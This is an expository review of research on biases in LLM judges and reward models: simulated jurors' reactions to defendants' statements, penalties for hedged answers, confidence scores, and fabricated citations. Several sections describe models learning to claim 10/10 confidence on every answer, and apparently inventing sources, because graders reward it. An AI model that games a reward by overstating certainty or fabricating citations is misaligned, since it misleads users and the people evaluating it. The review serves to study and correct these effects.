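How much an expert knows may matter less than lawyers would hope. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), Parrott, Neal and colleagues varied how much knowledge a forensic expert displayed in a mock trial. The effects were statistically significant but of little practical use in predicting what the mock jurors decided. The expert's knowledge mainly changed how much jurors liked the expert, and they preferred the less knowledgeable one. So even jurors who pay attention to content may not reward the better-informed witness.

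### The same case with and without the defendant's statement

A defendant has more to gain from being believed than any other witness. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) measured how much a defendant's statement changes the decisions of language models playing jurors. The test, JuryBench, has 500 invented criminal cases under US law. Each case has two alternative defendants with different backgrounds, each with a statement of about 15 sentences. Each of 20 models plays twelve invented jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and each juror decides every case with and without the statement. Wu counts 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

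In one case, a woman's partner died of a single stab wound during an argument in her apartment. A kitchen knife from the apartment had her fingerprints on it, and a history of threatening messages was attributed to him. She says in her statement that he came at her with a bottle. The evidence neither supports nor rules this out, so these jurors cannot verify her claim, and she is the person it would help.

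Jurors choose from a list of charges that includes "not guilty". A legal expert gave every charge a severity score from 0, for an acquittal, to 15, for the gravest crimes. The statement effect for one juror and one defendant is

SE = severity without the statement − severity with the statement

If a juror would have convicted on a charge of severity 10 but convicts on one of severity 7 after reading the statement, the statement's effect is 3. A positive effect means that the statement helped the defendant. The success rate is the share of decisions with a positive effect, and the hurt rate is the share with a negative effect. Six of the 20 models show the range of results.

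| Model | Average statement effect | Success rate | Hurt rate | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Across all 20 models, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same. The average effect was towards harsher verdicts in 15 models, but it was usually small, and the mean over all 20 was about −0.11 on the 15-point scale. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, statements helped slightly more often than they hurt, but the average verdict was still harsher because the increases in severity were larger than the reductions.

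Decisions were divided enough that the verdicts could easily have shifted. The most common verdict in each case accounted for 64.5% of decisions on average, and only three cases were unanimous.

Some of the verdict changes are probably noise. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Wu does not report how often verdicts changed when a model decided the same case twice. Random changes should raise the success rate and the hurt rate by about the same amount, so the gap between the two rates is safer evidence than either alone. The hurt rate exceeds the success rate by nearly 8 points in Qwen3 and by about a tenth of a point in GPT-5.5. When there was a statement, the prompt also told jurors to "especially consider the speech from the defendant", which may have increased the statement's influence.

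### Why a statement can make things worse

Wu looks for an explanation in the short reasons the simulated jurors gave. Some read remorse as an admission of guilt, and some thought an inconsistent statement weakened the defendant's credibility. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant without the statement but convicted with it, citing the defendant's "own admission". Other jurors accepted an excuse. In a case about a murder weapon, one played by Gemini 3 Flash acquitted a woman after she said she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation.

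A defendant's statement can lead to a harsher verdict even if jurors have no prejudice against defendants who speak. The woman in the stabbing case says that she "reacted" when her partner attacked her and that she only wanted to make him stop. This admits that she stabbed him, which no witness had seen. The rest of the statement helps her, but nothing in the evidence confirms it. A juror who trusts the admission more than the rest is using the same reasoning as the rules on statements against interest. JuryBench does not specify correct verdicts, so it cannot show which changes were mistakes.

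Wu also tested which features of a statement were associated with milder verdicts. The legal expert rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional power and again for remorse. The third measure, background fit, was the juror's score on the political scale multiplied by a score for how far the defendant's background would appeal to liberals or conservatives. It was positive when the background suited the juror's politics. In most models, statements helped the defendant more when the fit was better, and no model showed a significant effect in the other direction. Emotional power and remorse were less consistent, helping the defendant with some models and hurting with others.

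The instructions given to each juror partly explain this result, because they included the line "your role background may affect your decision". Evaluators of AI responses do not usually receive an invented biography and a hint to use it. The result is of some use to a lawyer choosing a model to rehearse a trial, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary LLM judge favours authors who resemble it.

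### The comparison with human juries

Wu concludes that simulated jurors match many findings about human jurors. The direct evidence comes from 12 American adults without legal training, who decided 25 of the 500 cases. Their average statement effect was −0.29. They became more lenient in 13% of decisions, harsher in 17% and did not change in 70%. Those who became harsher most often said they took remorse as a sign of guilt, and some found the statements performative.

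The comparison with the models is weak, although these figures look much like theirs. The difference between 13% and 17% is about ten decisions out of 300. The procedures also differed. The human jurors gave a verdict, read the statement, then decided again, and had to explain any change. Some may have kept their first verdict to appear consistent or to avoid having to explain. The models answered separate prompts, so they had no earlier verdict to change.

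Twenty-five cases are also too few to characterise a juror. Grok-4.3's average effect is +0.31 on the full set but −0.31 on these 25. The models' averages on the smaller set range from +0.50 to −0.92, so almost any human average near zero would have resembled that of some models.

The materials limit the comparison further. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants, the jurors and the statements. Its instructions were to write speeches aimed at an acquittal, which could offer justifications, appeal to the jury's emotions, express remorse or combine these. A practising lawyer, told to flag any statement that contradicted the record or introduced decisive new facts, reviewed the results and sent back 67 cases. Real defendants often testify because they have new facts, and a prosecutor then questions them about those facts. Real jurors also see the defendant's face, and they discuss the case with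 eleven other people before they vote.

JuryBench therefore measures how jurors react to a plea that adds little evidence. Such a plea should usually not change a good fact-finder's verdict, so the high share of unchanged verdicts is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the same models would resist a detailed false alibi. GPT-5.4 also served as one of the 20 jurors and might have favoured its own writing, but its average effect was only −0.06.

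The timing of the plea may explain some of this stability. In JuryBench, the models read the plea together with the rest of the case, and no condition lets a defendant respond after being convicted. Yao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 was far easier to sway with a reply to its refusal than with the same words in a fresh request.

### Sympathy for a convicted general

Professional judges have training that jurors lack, and they know that they should ignore some of what they read. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students on a single case. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the experiment and run it on the human participants. The case was an appeal by a senior military officer whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question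 was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

Half of the participants received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported reversing it. The experiment also varied the description of the officer, who either deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. These details about the officer had no bearing on the legal question, although a judge might argue that remorse is some evidence of what he had intended.

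When the earlier decision supported the conviction, the human judges upheld it in 40% of cases for the sympathetic officer and in all cases for the unsympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld it in 25 of 25 runs for the sympathetic officer and 24 of 25 for the unsympathetic one. Over the whole experiment, the officer's character had a statistically significant effect on the judges but not on GPT-4o or the students. GPT-4o and the students followed the earlier decision, which had no significant effect on the judges.

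The human figures are rough because only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions. The judges upheld the sympathetic officer's conviction more often when the earlier decision pointed towards reversal than when it pointed towards upholding it, an odd result which hints that chance may have contributed a good deal to the figures. The 100 runs of GPT-4o measure only how consistently one model answers, so they can't be treated as a sample of 100 judges.

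None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They cited the statute and the earlier decisions, as GPT-4o did. A reader of those reasons alone would not have guessed that the officer's character made any difference. The explanations that simulated jurors gave in JuryBench call for caution too, since a plausible reason for a verdict may not be what produced it.

Later models gave mixed results. The full trial judgment and earlier decision were too long for GPT-4o, so it read only summaries of them. Posner and Saran then gave the complete file to several models that could take longer inputs, and had each decide the case at two randomness settings. Of the eight tests, three showed sympathy for the remorseful officer, one showed the reverse and four showed no effect. GPT-4.1 showed sympathy at one setting but not at the other.

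Posner and Saran report that the subtle details that arouse sympathy appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the summaries may have removed those details. When a revised prompt told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the officer's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. It seems to have processed the details and given them no weight. Differences between the models are as likely an explanation as the summaries.

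Posner and Saran doubt that ignoring sympathy makes GPT-4o the better judge, because the law students ignored it too, and few people would prefer a student to an experienced judge. This argument has some force in a courtroom, where a judge may have good reasons to soften a rule, but less in AI evaluation, where a developer usually wants the grader to apply the scoring guide as written.

The experiment also differs from cases where speakers make claims in their own favour. The officer's regret was part of a statement of facts that both sides had agreed on, so the judges had no reason to doubt it and only had to decide whether it was relevant. A claim like "I ran all the tests" is plainly relevant to whether the code works, but a judge has to decide whether to believe it. A model that is good at ignoring irrelevant facts may still believe a false claim about something relevant.

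### When nobody sees the errors

The experiments on confident witnesses end with someone telling the participants what really happened. Sah and colleagues tested what people do when nobody tells them. Their participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received advice from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their guesses. Closer guesses earned more lottery tickets. In the first study, with 184 people, some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. Each type was either right or wrong on the first five photographs, and participants saw the true weight after each one. They gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, much like those the mistaken witnesses had received.

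In the second study, participants either could not get information about an adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers now swayed them whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident.

People discount confidence once they can see an error, or can see that the speaker had no grounds for being sure. An LLM judge that scores one response at a time rarely sees either. Unlike participants who learned the true weight after each photograph, it doesn't learn the correct answer after each response, and it doesn't remember whether the same model's earlier confident answers were right. If it catches an error within the response, it has the same chance to discount the confidence as the students who read about the campus theft. Otherwise, like the people in the second study, it has no record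 to consult.

Developers can supply that record by testing a model on questions with known answers and telling the judge how it did. For example, the agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues badly overestimated their success. Knowing how badly would give a judge good reason to discount their next prediction, which it would not have from the prediction alone.

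## Stated confidence before LLM judges and reward models

Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors trusted a confident witness until they learned that he was wrong. Language models that grade answers also respond to stated confidence, but they tend to mark answers down for doubt and give little or no credit for certainty. Two experiments from 2024, one with LLM judges and one with reward models, established much of this by changing how confident an answer sounded without changing the answer itself. Developers have since replaced all the models involved, so the figures apply to an earlier generation of graders. Tests from 2026 show which findings still hold.

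### Doubt added to right answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark built from answers that people had already marked right or wrong. Its first part has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. GPT-4o made two more versions of each answer by adding an epistemic marker, a phrase of certainty such as "I am confident" in one and a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure" in the other. The researchers took the 20 most common phrases of each kind from earlier language-model output and used the more common ones more often. They checked the new versions by hand and corrected about 2% of them.

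Five judges marked the answers. Each received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and could reply only "yes" or "no". "I'm not sure" adds no information when a judge already has the reference answer, so the judge should give the phrase a likelihood ratio of 1.

EMBER measures a judge's sensitivity with a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change when the phrase appears:

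verdict switch rate = share going from right to wrong + share going from wrong to right

When Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, graded GPT-4's correct answers, phrases of doubt changed 47.3% of its verdicts from right to wrong and 0.1% from wrong to right. The switch rate was 47.4%, and accuracy fell by 47.2 points. The two measures can differ by more than this, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure but add up in the switch rate.

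The next table covers GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | With certainty | With doubt | Wrong answers rejected: plain | With doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
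| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

None of the judges accepted more right answers when the answers claimed to be certain. Right answers were accepted most often when they said nothing about confidence and least often when they expressed doubt. Doubt lowered acceptance much less with the larger Llama model than with the smaller one, but size was no guarantee, since GPT-4o lost 19 points.

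The row for GPT-4-turbo corrects an apparent error in the paper. The paper's combined results show this judge accepting more right answers when they contained doubt, and the researchers describe it as an exception. But in the separate results for the two sets of questions, its acceptance of right answers fell when they contained doubt, from 84.5% to 81.0% on one set and from 98.0% to 95.1% on the other. Those figures average to the ones listed under wrong answers in the combined results, so the columns for right and wrong answers seem to have been swapped. With the swap corrected, GPT-4-turbo follows the same pattern as the other four judges.

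Doubt also made the judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 87.2% of wrong answers when they expressed doubt, compared with 46.8% when they were plain, but it rejected more right answers too. It accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 42 points when they were plain and by 35 points when they expressed doubt. It could therefore still tell them apart almost as well as before, and most of the damage came from its stricter standard.

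A stricter standard for hedged responses can distort comparisons between models, because some models hedge more than others. In a further test, Llama-3-70B compared responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model and preferred the stronger one's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added phrases of doubt to the stronger model's responses alone, the figure fell to 22.8%. A leaderboard based on this judge would have ranked the weaker model higher because the stronger one sounded unsure.

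### Phrases that say more than "not sure"

Some of the phrases in EMBER do more than express doubt. A strict reader might treat "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (10.3% of the phrases of doubt) and "I don't know" (4.4%) as refusals to answer, and "seems unlikely" (6.7%) as a denial of whatever follows. If GPT-4o had rejected every right answer containing one of these three phrases and ignored all the others, that alone could explain its loss of 19 points. The same behaviour could explain less than half of Llama-3-8B's loss.

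People, however, were about equally accurate with or without the same phrases. The researchers recruited nine people through a university and divided them into three groups, each of which marked 100 answers with the reference answers in view. Accuracy was 87.3% for the group given plain answers, 87.3% for the group whose answers contained phrases of certainty and 87.0% for the group whose answers contained phrases of doubt.

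The researchers' conclusion that people show no bias is a little too strong. The figures combine right and wrong answers, so if a person became stricter, higher accuracy on the wrong answers would partly offset lower accuracy on the right ones. On the same combined measure, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell only from about 90.6% to 89.4%, and a test with nine people could easily miss a change of that size. The test does rule out anything like Llama-3-8B's fall from about 87% to 54%, or GPT-4o's from 91% to 76%.

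These results are compatible with the experiments on mock jurors, who believed confident witnesses when they had little other evidence. The nine markers had an answer key. People seem able to set confidence aside when they can check the answer, but several of the LLM judges failed to do so.

### Choosing between two responses

EMBER's second part has 823 pairs of responses to an instruction. One response in each pair is right and the other is wrong, and the pairs cover every combination of plain, certain and doubtful wording. The judges had no reference answer here. They saw each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first response could not affect the result.

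| Right response | Wrong response | Llama-3-8B chose the right one | GPT-4o chose the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Doubtful | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Certain | Plain | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Doubtful | Certain | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Doubtful | Plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |

When only the right response expressed doubt, Llama-3-8B chose it slightly less than half the time. All five judges preferred a wrong response to a right one that expressed doubt more often when the wrong response was stated plainly than when it claimed to be certain.

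A judge without an answer key has some reason to prefer the more confident response. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions and asked them to say how sure they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. If exactly one of two such answers is right, the odds favour the certain one by (0.53 × 0.68) / (0.47 × 0.32), or about 2.4 to 1. A judge that cannot otherwise decide should therefore choose the certain answer, so part of the penalty in the paired test may be sensible. This reasoning does not apply to the first part of EMBER, where the judges had the reference answers.

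The researchers tried two changes to the prompt with Llama-3-70B: adding a warning that the markers "may be deceiving", and asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. They report that both made the judge more robust. That holds in the paired test, where the penalty for a right response that expressed doubt, set against a plain wrong one, fell from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. But on GPT-4's right answers in the first part, the penalty for doubt grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning. A judge that has to write out its reasons may treat "I'm not sure" as a defect to discuss, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

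### A number at the end of the response

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined how reward models respond to explicit scores such as "Confidence: 9". They used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They added a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

They then made four comparisons. With no confidence scores attached, the reward models generally preferred the better response. Given two copies of a good response, one with a high score and one with a low score, the models preferred the copy with the high score. They did the same with two copies of a bad response. When the good response had a low score and the bad one had a high score, the bad response won much more often than it had without scores.

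The two comparisons of identical responses are the important controls, because differences in length, tone or content can't explain the result. A developer would want a preference for a stated confidence of 9 over 2 when the response is good, but the same preference is a fault when the response is bad.

Leng and colleagues also tested whether their instructions had caused the bias. Every prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, which might have led the reward models to treat a high number as part of a good reply. When they removed that request and left only the scores, the bias weakened but did not disappear. Its size varied between reward models.

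The experiment compared high scores with low ones, so it can't show whether a high score helps a response or a low score hurts it. Zhou and colleagues included plain wording in a similar test of one reward model. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with replies that contained only an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. If these rewards follow the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the model would prefer a plain opening to a certain one 96% of the time and a certain one to a doubtful one 94% of the time. The three types of wording ranked in the same order in EMBER, although the replies in Zhou and colleagues' test contained no answers.

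Zhou and colleagues also searched the human preference data behind this reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the responses that annotators preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). The annotators therefore showed only a mild dislike of doubt, and even that may be partly because responses that expressed doubt were worse in other ways.

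### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, neither of which requires knowing which answers are right. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm for training a language model to get higher rewards.

They start with preference data in which one response to each prompt is better than the other. They make two copies of each response and attach a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. This gives four versions for each prompt. The reward model then trains to reduce this loss, averaged over the prompts:

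loss = −[log σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) + log σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high))]

R is the reward, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term is small when the good response gets a higher reward with a high confidence score than with a low one, and the second is small when the bad response gets a higher reward with a low score. If the reward model gives a bad response 1 point more for high confidence than for low, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the second term adds 1.31 to the loss. If training reverses the gap, σ(1) is 0.73 and the term adds 0.31.

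The formula doesn't compare good responses with bad ones, so the researchers applied it to reward models already trained to make that comparison. They also filtered the data, because in some pairs of mathematical solutions both responses reach the same correct answer by different methods, and a loss that required low confidence in one of them would train the model incorrectly. Where the data had quality scores, they kept only pairs whose scores differed widely.

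### Adjusting the reward during training

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its output. The training program removes the confidence score from the response, so that the score can't influence the reward model, and obtains a reward r̂ for the rest. It compares r̂ with a running average of recent rewards, r̄, and treats the response as good if it is above average. The reward used in training is

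r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and w sets the strength of the correction, which was 2 in the main experiments. After each batch, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the mean of the batch.

With the correction, high stated confidence raises the reward only for responses that the reward model scores above average. Suppose the average score is 1.0 and a response scores 1.5. With a stated confidence of 0.9, the correction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the final reward is 1.9. With a stated confidence of 0.1, the final reward is 1.1. For a response that scores 0.5, the final reward is 0.1 with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 0.9 with a stated confidence of 0.1.

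This rule has two weaknesses. It relies on the reward model's score, so a model trained with it learns to predict that score, which may differ from whether the answer is right. The correction is also linear in s, so stating an honest 70% is never the best choice. If the expected score is above average, the model gets the most reward by stating full confidence, even if the answer is only slightly more likely than not to be right. If the expected score is below average, it gets the most reward by stating no confidence.

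### What the repairs achieved

Leng and colleagues measured calibration with expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. They grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC here measures whether right answers have higher stated confidence than wrong ones. The table shows results for Llama3-8B answering directly, without written reasoning, on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

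| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| Retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| Adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 0.486 |

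Both repairs reduced calibration error and kept accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The results were less impressive on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 77% of the time can reach zero calibration error by stating 77% confidence in every answer, but that doesn't help identify which answers are right. Some of the improvement in calibration is of this kind. On TruthfulQA, the adjusted reward gave the lowest calibration error, yet the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. A judge comparing two answers from that model should ignore the model's stated confidence.

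In the second repair, raising w from 0.5 to 2 cut calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but it also slightly lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 8.03 to 7.87. Using both repairs together worked no better than using one.

The idea behind the first repair worked better with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Leng and colleagues added their two confidence terms to the standard DPO objective for Mistral-7B. On school arithmetic problems with written reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and calibration error fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Further training on the same data without the confidence terms gave an AUROC of 0.595 and a calibration error of 0.346, so the terms account for much of the gain.

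### Everyone claims a ten

The row for the ordinary, uncorrected reward model gives the results of training in which stated confidence earns a reward. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts in that condition asked the model being trained for a confidence score, and the reward model graded the reply with that score attached.

The effect is clearest on the arithmetic problems that Llama3-8B had to answer without showing its working. It was right 10.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.895. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 here, which is possible only if the model claimed 10 out of 10 for virtually every answer. Its AUROC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance. On professional questions in law, medicine, accounting and teaching, adding the same two figures suggests that its average stated confidence rose from about 91% to almost 100%, while it got half of the questions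 right.

The researchers trained another copy with the same reward model but never asked it for a confidence score during training. Its average confidence on the professional questions stayed at about 91%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.607 before training and 0.505 for the copy that had earned rewards for its scores. At least in this model, the scores became worthless because training rewarded them, not because of reinforcement learning in general. The effect in Mistral-7B was weaker and less consistent.

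These results for Llama3-8B only partly support Leng and colleagues' further claim that ordinary training worsens calibration. When the models answered directly, the copy that never had to state its confidence during training had a lower calibration error than the starting model on four of the six test sets.

A confidence score of 10 on every answer is no more informative than "I checked this" on every answer, but the reward model still rewards it, so training doesn't discourage it. The starting model's scores were weak evidence, and training removed what little value they had.

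*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how reward models that treat confidence as a sign of quality lead models to replace hedged wording with confident wording, whatever their actual certainty. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that in the older GPT and Llama-2 families, the versions trained on human feedback used more phrases expressing certainty than doubt, while the base models used more expressing doubt.

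A length penalty meant to stop padding may also discourage models from expressing doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that models may write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate more.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds such a reward to study its effects. It lists eleven expressions, including "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt". The reward rises with the share of the list that a response uses, up to a maximum of 0.5. Six of the eleven are enough to reach the maximum, and the reward does not depend on whether the answer is right.

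This also harms people who rely on the resulting models. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game in which they could accept an assistant's answer or look it up. In the first 20 rounds, the assistant gave some participants five confident wrong answers and others five hesitant right ones. For the remaining 30 rounds, its confidence matched its accuracy. In those rounds, participants who had seen the hesitant right answers made the right choice 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had seen the confident wrong ones, even though the latter got feedback after every round.

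### Tests on newer graders

Reward models in 2026 still had the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) says a reward model should rank answers in this order, from best to worst: right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. The researchers added expressions of uncertainty to the start of answers and compared the rewards. Every model they tested gave wrong answers higher rewards without a hedge than with one. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

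The correction reduced the bias in every model. It also made the reward models favour uncertainty more in general, which could have encouraged hedging everywhere. But when a reward model could already rank the unhedged answers correctly, it still preferred direct answers after the correction. The risk remains on questions the reward model can't judge, where hedging may become the new way to get a higher score.

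Newer LLM judges also respond to confidence. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as reviewers of scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident version and a tentative version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, and was told to leave the science unchanged. Each reviewer saw one version at a time. The confident style had a strong and consistent advantage across models, while differences between native and non-native English mattered much less.

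The tentative versions differed from the originals much more than the confident ones did. They had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions had 3.2 expressions of certainty, against 1.9. The gap between the two styles is therefore probably due more to a penalty for doubt than to a reward for certainty, as in EMBER.

Some of that penalty may be fair, because it is hard to hedge a scientific paper without changing what it claims. In an example from the researchers' introduction, a method that works "while preserving" the content of a paper becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could reasonably give less credit for the second. On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, the tentative versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. When the researchers removed the hedges and expressions of certainty,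 the tentative versions' score rose only to 0.935, so the wording of the hedges does not account for the whole difference.

Results in *JudgeProfile* (2026) hint that some LLM judges now favour a little hedging. The paper reports how well dozens of response attributes predict the judges' preferences. Assertiveness counts in a response's favour and predicts preferences with 64.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Hedging (54.3%) and acknowledging limitations (58.5%) also count in its favour. But these figures describe associations, not the effect of adding a hedge to a fixed answer. Responses that acknowledge limitations may also be more detailed, and detail (63.5%) is a stronger predictor than hedging or acknowledging limitations. The controlled tests are better evidence, and they still find a penalty for hedging.

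### How much a newer model's confidence is worth

How much weight a judge should give stated confidence depends on how well current models use it and on the form it takes. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios where it should have been certain and others where it should not. The model consistently expressed certainty in the first group. In the second, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could decline to answer and 80% when it gave a number. If "consistently" means close to 100%, a claim of certainty has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in words and only 1.25 as a number. These ratios measure how strongly the claim indicates that the model had grounds to be certain, not that its answer was right.

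A high confidence score may also depend more on which model gave it than on whether the answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models that question and how confident they were in their answers. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100. Within each model, confidence had little to do with being right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was correct (a correlation of 0.12), but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. If a judge compares an answer with a stated confidence of 88 to one with 68, the gap may mostly reflect which models wrote them.

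*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests a reason. In four models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the researchers removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the remainder still predicted commitment but predicted correctness little better than chance. Stated confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness in four reasoning models.

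### Rewarding accurate confidence

When developers know the right answers, they can reward a model for accurately stating how likely it is to be right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a form of the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. The reward is 2py − p², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of p. Its expected Brier reward is 1.4p − p². Claiming certainty earns 0.40 on average, claiming 50% earns 0.45, and claiming 70% earns 0.49, the highest possible. The Brier reward therefore removes the incentive to claim extreme confidence levels, which PPO-C leaves in place. In the experiments, the Brier reward sharply reduced both calibration error and overconfident wrong answers, and slightly improved accuracy.

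It requires a y for every answer in training, so it suits questions with an answer key. Leng and colleagues designed their repairs for open-ended requests without one, where a reward model's score has to stand in for correctness.

A reward based on the stated confidence score may also leave the rest of the answer unchanged. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, points out that a model can give well-calibrated scores and still write every answer as a plain statement. Readers take plain statements as confident ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants who saw only the opening of an answer relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that claimed certainty. The graders in EMBER favoured plain answers most, so a model trained on their verdicts could learn to sound confident without stating any confidence.

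## Credentials, citations and source labels before LLM judges

A response can also rely on other people's credibility by citing a study or naming an expert. An evaluator's label saying who wrote the response can have a similar effect. Language models react to all of these, though not always by trusting the response more.

### What a citation claims

A citation is an unusual claim because it gives readers a title, author and year they can look up, whereas they can't look up whether an author felt certain. It implies that the source exists and that it supports the statement beside it. A judge without a search tool can't check either point unless it knows the source from training, so it must take the citation on trust.

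Checking a citation can greatly change how strongly it indicates that an answer is right. Suppose a model cites a source in 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An unchecked citation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If a search finds a real, supporting source for 60% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, a citation that passes this check has a likelihood ratio of 12.

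Language models often invent sources when someone asks for them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve open models. Nine of them had been through post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. An estimated 34% of these nine models' answers contained an invented citation when the prompt only asked the question, compared with 74% when it also asked for at least two citations. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the figure to 45%, so length accounts for only part of the increase.

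Newer models may expose readers to more invented references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models without search tools. In every pair, the newer model gave more invented references per response, mainly because it cited much more. The invented share of its references rose in only two pairs. The paper's tentative explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and the models keep citing without them.

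A grader that counts sources would reward this habit. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which ones were real. It scored a post-trained model's answers higher than the untuned version's in 86% of pairs, largely because they cited more. But this doesn't show that such rewards caused the inventions, since most of the rise had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

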